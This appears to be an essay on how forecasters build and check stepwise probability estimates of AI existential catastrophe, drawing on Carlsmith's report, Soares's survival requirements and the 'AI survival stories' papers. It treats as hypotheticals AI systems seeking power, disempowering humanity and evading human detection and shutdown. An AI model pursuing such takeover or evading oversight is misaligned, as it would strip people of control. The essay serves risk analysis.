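Simplicia supports the idea with an analogy. A sceptic could have claimed that no one would build a good image generator, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right at once. Such generators exist, so these problems can't have been independent. But a reader pointed out that early generators produced strange pictures, and developers could improve them over time because a bad picture does little harm. The analogy is good evidence that problems can share a solution, but weak evidence about a situation in which the first failure is fatal.

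Byrnes added that a team's record could move the estimate either way. If developers noticed three problems only after they happened, one should doubt that they will prevent the fourth, but one can be somewhat more hopeful if they prevented every earlier problem. Conditioning on the past successes of Doomimir's opponents therefore requires knowing how they succeeded.

Pessimists can also make the reverse error, which overstates the probability of an outcome that any of several routes could produce. In the 2012 cryonics discussion, one commenter pointed out that people who refuse to put any of 100 necessary steps above 99% can't reach an estimate above 37%, while people who refuse to put any of 100 independent routes below 1% can't reach one below 63%. The commenter described cryonics both ways, as a list of everything that must go right and as a list of methods of recovering a mind, all of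 which must fail for cryonics to fail. A hostile writer could use the first description and a friendly writer the second.

Someone who lists many ways AI could cause a catastrophe can inflate the total in the same way. If one thing, such as a lasting ban on superintelligence, would block most of the routes, they tend to be open or closed together. Treating them as independent then overstates the total, whereas doing so for steps in a chain that share causes understates it. If all the routes lead to catastrophe in exactly the same futures, the total chance is no higher than the chance for a single route. Someone who accuses Carlsmith of ignoring connections between his premises should therefore look for connections between the alternative routes too.

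### Objections that an author can answer

A critic can make the charge specific, and calculate its effect on the estimate, in three ways. If a step's probability is too low given the earlier steps, the critic can propose a better figure. The product changes in proportion, so raising a step from 50% to 80% multiplies the product by 1.6. If the list omits a route to the outcome, the critic can describe it and estimate its probability in the cases where the listed steps fail. If several steps share a cause, the critic can estimate how likely that cause is and calculate the product with and without it.

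The size of the change matters because a valid objection may barely change the estimate. For example, readers were probably right to object to the war step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's AI forecast, but correcting it would still have left the result below 1%.

A critic may not always need to name the faulty step, because a pattern in the numbers can also be evidence of a mistake. Kaufman's spreadsheet includes a ten-step cryonics estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who gave nine of the steps 80% and the other 50%, for a total of 1 in 15. A critic could reasonably suspect that Hanson was not distinguishing between easy steps and hard ones. If the nine should have averaged 90%, the total would be about 1 in 5. This objection can't be made against every stepwise estimate, because it wouldn't work against Kaufman's own, where the steps' chances of success range from 5% to 100%.

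Yudkowsky's criticism of Silver was a fair use of the charge because it gave Silver something definite to dispute. It named the last two stages of the nomination forecast and compared the figure Silver had implied for them with a market price. Readers can also calculate how the criticism affects the original forecast. Trump's chance in August would have been 4.6% instead of 1.6%, using the market's 74% for the last two stages together and keeping 50% for each of the first four. To reach 12%, roughly the figure Silver later preferred, the first four stages would have needed about 63% each, so the error Yudkowsky named accounts for only part of the difference.

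His attack on Kaufman used the charge unfairly. He named no step, route or shared cause and gave no better number, so Kaufman could only defend the whole estimate at once. A specific objection was available. One step on the list was that the current freezing process preserves enough of the brain, but Kaufman expected to live for decades, and a better process might replace it before he died. If there was a 30% chance of that, and the new process was certain to work, the chance of passing the preservation step would rise from 5% to 33.5%, and the spreadsheet's estimate from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 370. Kaufman could have disputed the 30%, or accepted it and still declined to sign up.

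## Checking an estimate by breaking down the opposite outcome

An author can check their own estimate instead of waiting for a critic to find the faulty number. The chance that a catastrophe happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, so someone who has estimated one can estimate the other separately and see whether they do. This tests the first estimate only if the second could have disagreed with it.

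### Why reversing the list is not enough

Carlsmith's positive version could not have given a result inconsistent with his original 5%, because the chance that at least one of the six steps fails is one minus the chance that all six happen. Middling answers still determine the result. If all six are 50%, the chance of survival comes out at 63/64, which sounds like strong evidence of safety but depends only on the number of questions.

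Breaking down the opposite outcome can still reveal inconsistent estimates. Someone who gives a step a 40% chance of happening and later a 75% chance of not happening has to change at least one of those numbers. Carlsmith didn't expect doing this to remove much bias from his own estimate, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful.

### A conjunctive case for survival

Soares's alternative was to multiply the chances of the things survival requires. His example gave 50% to having at least 20 years to prepare, 75% to alignment being fairly easy and 60% to a competent research culture, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Middling answers make catastrophe look likely here. Giving 50% to each of three requirements for survival implies an 87.5% chance of catastrophe, whereas giving 50% to each of three steps towards catastrophe implies 12.5%. Trying both lists shows how much of each result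 comes from the format. According to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the real difficulty is reconciling an account in which catastrophe requires several things to happen with one in which survival does.

Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he doubted that survival needs all three things. He thought humanity might survive with less time, and that a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He also wondered what a probability for "we need all three" would mean, since anyone who gives humanity some chance without all three has already denied the claim. He suggested asking how likely one would be to become nearly convinced of it after much more thought.

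Carlsmith's objection weakens the conclusion that survival has at most a 22.5% chance, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. That depends on how likely survival is if the three requirements aren't all met, which neither man estimated.

### What two lists allow together

The probabilities of some events often limit the probability of another without determining it. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) gives an example with two events that have probabilities of 70% and 20%. The probability that both happen or neither does can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the events overlap.

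A list of steps towards catastrophe and a list of steps towards survival limit the chance of catastrophe in similar ways, depending on whether the steps on each list are necessary or jointly sufficient. The table pairs Soares's 22.5% with a three-step case for catastrophe at 12.5%.

| Steps towards catastrophe (12.5%) | Steps towards survival (22.5%) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Sufficient | Between 12.5% and 77.5% |
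| Sufficient | Necessary | At least 77.5% |
| Necessary | Sufficient | At most 12.5% |
| Necessary | Necessary | Impossible: at most 12.5% and at least 77.5% |

In the first row, the two lists are compatible, but they leave 65% of the probability unassigned. In the second row, at least 65 percentage points of the probability of catastrophe must come from routes the first list omits. An author who accepts that row can't also say that omitted routes add only a point or two. In the last row, at least one of the probabilities is wrong, or one of the steps isn't necessary.

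The products of the two lists' probabilities can't add up to more than 100% if each list of steps is sufficient for its outcome, or to less than 100% if each is necessary. Multiplying usually gives small numbers, so two sufficient lists will rarely conflict even if their probabilities are poor. The check is therefore hardest to pass when the author defends some steps as necessary. Adding up alternative routes is different, because unpacking each outcome into separate routes can push the two totals above 100%.

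### Revising the lists until the totals add up

Soares's three requirements are not strictly necessary, and they are not sufficient either, because humanity could meet all three and still lose control through carelessness. To turn limits on the probability into a single estimate, a forecaster has to say what happens when a requirement fails.

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 accepts Soares's illustrative numbers and also gives 50% to each premise in Carlsmith's shorter list: that dangerous AI is feasible by 2070, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity. The first entries on the two lists conflict. Soares's gives a 50% chance that such AI is at least 20 years away, which leaves a 50% chance that it arrives before 2041. If the chance that it arrives by 2070 is also 50%, it has no chance of arriving in the 29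 years between, which the forecaster surely doesn't believe.

Suppose the forecaster gives those years 30%, leaving a 20% chance that dangerous AI doesn't arrive by 2070. If it doesn't arrive, humanity survives this danger until 2070 whether or not alignment is easy. Soares's list leaves out this route. The next table keeps his 75% and 60% for the middle period. It also adds two new guesses, one for the chance of surviving if AI arrives early and one for the chance of surviving if either of the other requirements fails.

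| Future | Chance | Chance of surviving in it | Adds to survival | Adds to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous AI by 2070 | 20% | 100% | 20 points | 0 |
| It arrives from 2041 to 2070, alignment is easy and researchers are competent | 13.5% | 100% | 13.5 points | 0 |
| It arrives from 2041 to 2070, but alignment is hard or researchers are not competent | 16.5% | 33% | 5.5 points | 11 points |
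| It arrives before 2041 | 50% | 30% | 15 points | 35 points |
| Total | 100% | | 54% | 46% |

The forecaster now has to reconcile the 46% with the list of steps towards catastrophe. The first premise must rise from 50% to 80%, and the other two, together with any omitted routes, must come to about 58% instead of the original 25%. If 58% seems far too high, the forecaster should reconsider the table. For example, raising the chance of surviving an early arrival from 30% to 60% would lower the total risk to 31% and the required 58% to about 39%. The forecaster can keep revising the table and the list until neither contains a number that he or she would reject.

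The totals in the table add up to 100% because every future appears in exactly one row, so the sum is not evidence that the estimate is right. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), which concerns probabilities produced by AI models, distinguishes accuracy, calibration and coherence. Accuracy means choosing the right answer, calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and coherence means that probabilities for related events agree. A model or a forecaster can be coherent and still repeatedly choose the wrong answer. The revision is valuable because it reveals guesses hidden in the products, such as the chance of surviving an early arrival.

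### Survival stories and an upper limit

Philosophers have recently published a version of this argument about limits. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful AI has goals that leave humanity alone;
- people can reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy it.

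They compare these to four layers of safety, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each layer a 90% chance of working gets a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction. That rises to about 6% if they give each layer a 50% chance, and about 66% if they give each a 10% chance.

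Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that this reverses the usual debate, which assumes that humanity will survive and then asks how a catastrophe could happen. Optimists then have to say what they expect to save us, but the arithmetic is still that of a four-step path to catastrophe in which each step is the failure of a layer.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that such a list gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in some way that isn't on it. A traditional list of premises gives a lower bound, so Dung recommends combining the two. Dung suggests that one missing survival story involves many superhuman AI systems existing at once, with aligned systems that might hold the misaligned ones in check.

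In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but probably won't. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, a fifth with a 20% chance of saving humanity after those failures would lower the risk only from 6.25% to 5%.

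Dung's limits are valid if the probabilities are right, but they provide little protection against compression, which can distort both in the same direction. A person who knows nothing about AI and answers 50% throughout would get a lower bound of 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and an upper bound of 6.25% from the four survival stories, a narrow range that would look precise. A conjunctive case for survival is a better test for compression because middling answers would raise the estimated risk instead of lowering it. The two limits also have to concern the same outcome. Carlsmith counts the permanent loss of human power as a step towards catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues don't count AI having political control if people keep a good deal of autonomy in their own lives.

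### Asking how humanity reaches a lasting safe state

Eli Lifland, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, wanted forecasters to think about survival the way board-game players think about winning. Players look for positions from which they would probably win, and ask how to reach them. For AI, the final position would be one in which aligned systems have reduced the chance of a takeover to almost zero. In an intermediate position, the major developers might have agreed to slow down, with safer AI systems watching for dangerous ones while researchers work on alignment.

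Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether some particular system would disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world would reach a point where nobody deploys such a system. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that several things must go wrong for any one project to cause a catastrophe, but that one such project is enough. If 30 projects each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 45%. It would be lower if the projects tended to succeed or fail together.

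The chance of catastrophe depends as much on how quickly humanity reaches safety as on the yearly danger. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 8% chance of reaching a lasting safe state. The chance that catastrophe comes first is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the yearly chance of reaching safety is only 2%, the chance that catastrophe comes first rises to 50%. A forecaster who thinks only about how a catastrophe could happen may overlook the yearly chance of reaching safety.

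Carlsmith replied that asking about the best outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including the misuse of obedient AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable without asking which are best.

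However, Carlsmith's estimate only runs to 2070, so humanity could avoid the catastrophe he was estimating without reaching a lasting safe state. At a constant risk of 2% a year, it would have a 37% chance of getting from 2021 to 2070 without a catastrophe. Lifland's question is better suited to estimates with no deadline. For a forecast to 2070, it is mainly useful as a reminder to consider how long the danger lasts and how many developers there are.

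### Survival lists also rest on judgement

Soares later wrote a much longer list of what has to go right, with about 16 requirements. For example, a leading developer must have enough time, its researchers must notice every lethal problem early, and governments must not interfere. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. One sceptic replied that the list was probably a good statement of what Soares thought had to happen, but not an argument that those things were necessary. Readers could judge the requirements, and the claim that all of them were needed, only by how plausible they felt.

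The sceptic also disputed Soares's use of the American government's response to COVID-19 as a sign of how badly governments would handle AI. The sceptic thought the relevant agency would be the Department of Defense, which seemed much more competent. Another reader noticed that the list assumed an uncontrolled AI would defeat humanity, which should have been a premise with its own probability.

Given these objections, an author can't treat the survival list as the standard and correct only the list of steps towards catastrophe. Soares himself said that some of his requirements could substitute for each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. The objections don't favour the catastrophe list either, because it also rests on judgement.

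### Splitting a step

An author can also test a single step by splitting it in two and checking whether the product matches the original estimate. For example, Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. One could estimate the probability that people fail to contain those systems, and then the probability that, if they fail, the loss of power becomes worldwide and permanent. If those estimates are 65% and 60%, their product is 39%, which is close enough to the original 40%. If both are 50%, the product is 25%, and at least one of the three numbers has to change.

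Whether the total rises or falls doesn't show which number is wrong, because a forecaster who compresses probabilities gets a lower total after splitting a step, whether that step is likely or unlikely. Splitting reveals an inconsistency, but the author needs evidence about the step to resolve it.

The test works only if the author doesn't adjust the new answers to fit the old one, as Carlsmith partly did when he kept his longer and shorter versions consistent. Asking someone else for the new answers, or waiting a few weeks before giving them, would help. Carlsmith thought that expanding his six premises into many more might help expose hidden requirements, but he didn't try it. Splitting the premises won't reveal an omitted route to the outcome, because the longer list still describes the same route.

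### Estimating the outcome directly

A forecaster should write down a direct estimate of the outcome's probability before seeing the steps, because afterwards it is hard to think of a number that the product of the step probabilities hasn't influenced. If the direct estimate counts only the routes to the outcome that the steps cover, and it still differs from the product, at least one of the two is wrong. The difference doesn't show which one to trust. The direct estimate may be too high, because people tend to overestimate combinations of events when they judge them as a whole.

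The gap is more useful when the author spreads it over the steps. Suppose six steps multiply to 2% but the direct estimate was 20%. The steps average about 52% each, and would have to average about 76% to match the direct estimate. The author can then check which steps could plausibly be that likely, given everything before them. If several could, the product was probably too low. If the author can point to two steps that are in fact unlikely, he or she probably overlooked them when making the direct estimate.

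This check can show that an estimate is distorted by compression, poor conditioning or a forgotten difficulty, but not which one is responsible. It also fails when the same mistaken belief about AI has shaped both estimates, because they may then agree closely and both be wrong.

### Putting a shared cause first

The author can also make a shared cause the first premise and compare the new total with the old one. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith sketched such an argument with only two questions: whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070 and, if it does, how likely Yudkowsky and his colleagues are to be right in expecting a catastrophe.

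Suppose the answers are 65% for arrival and 20% for Yudkowsky's group being right. Catastrophe has a 90% chance if they are right and a 5% chance if they are wrong. The total is then

0.65 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.143

or about 14%. Roughly 12 of those 14 points come from the possibility that the pessimists are right, so the author knows which number deserves the most thought.

The same check limits how pessimistic a list of requirements for survival can be. If humanity has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements, it has a 2.8% chance of meeting them all. But suppose there is a 10% chance that people will turn out to be far more competent than Soares expects, in which case they have a 98% chance of meeting each requirement. That possibility alone contributes about 7 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. Soares accepted this reasoning and wrote that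 listing more problems couldn't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly argues that someone with no opinion about the four layers of safety should put the risk higher than it first appears, because the layers' failures may be correlated. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, all four fail about 6% of the time when their failures are independent, but 50% of the time when either all of them fail or none do.

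Putting the cause first can show that an author has conditioned too little, but only for causes somebody has thought of. It also moves much of the uncertainty into one number, such as the 20% for Yudkowsky's group, which may be no easier to estimate than the original steps. An author who chose that number by judging how trustworthy the pessimists seem would still have to examine their arguments about AI.
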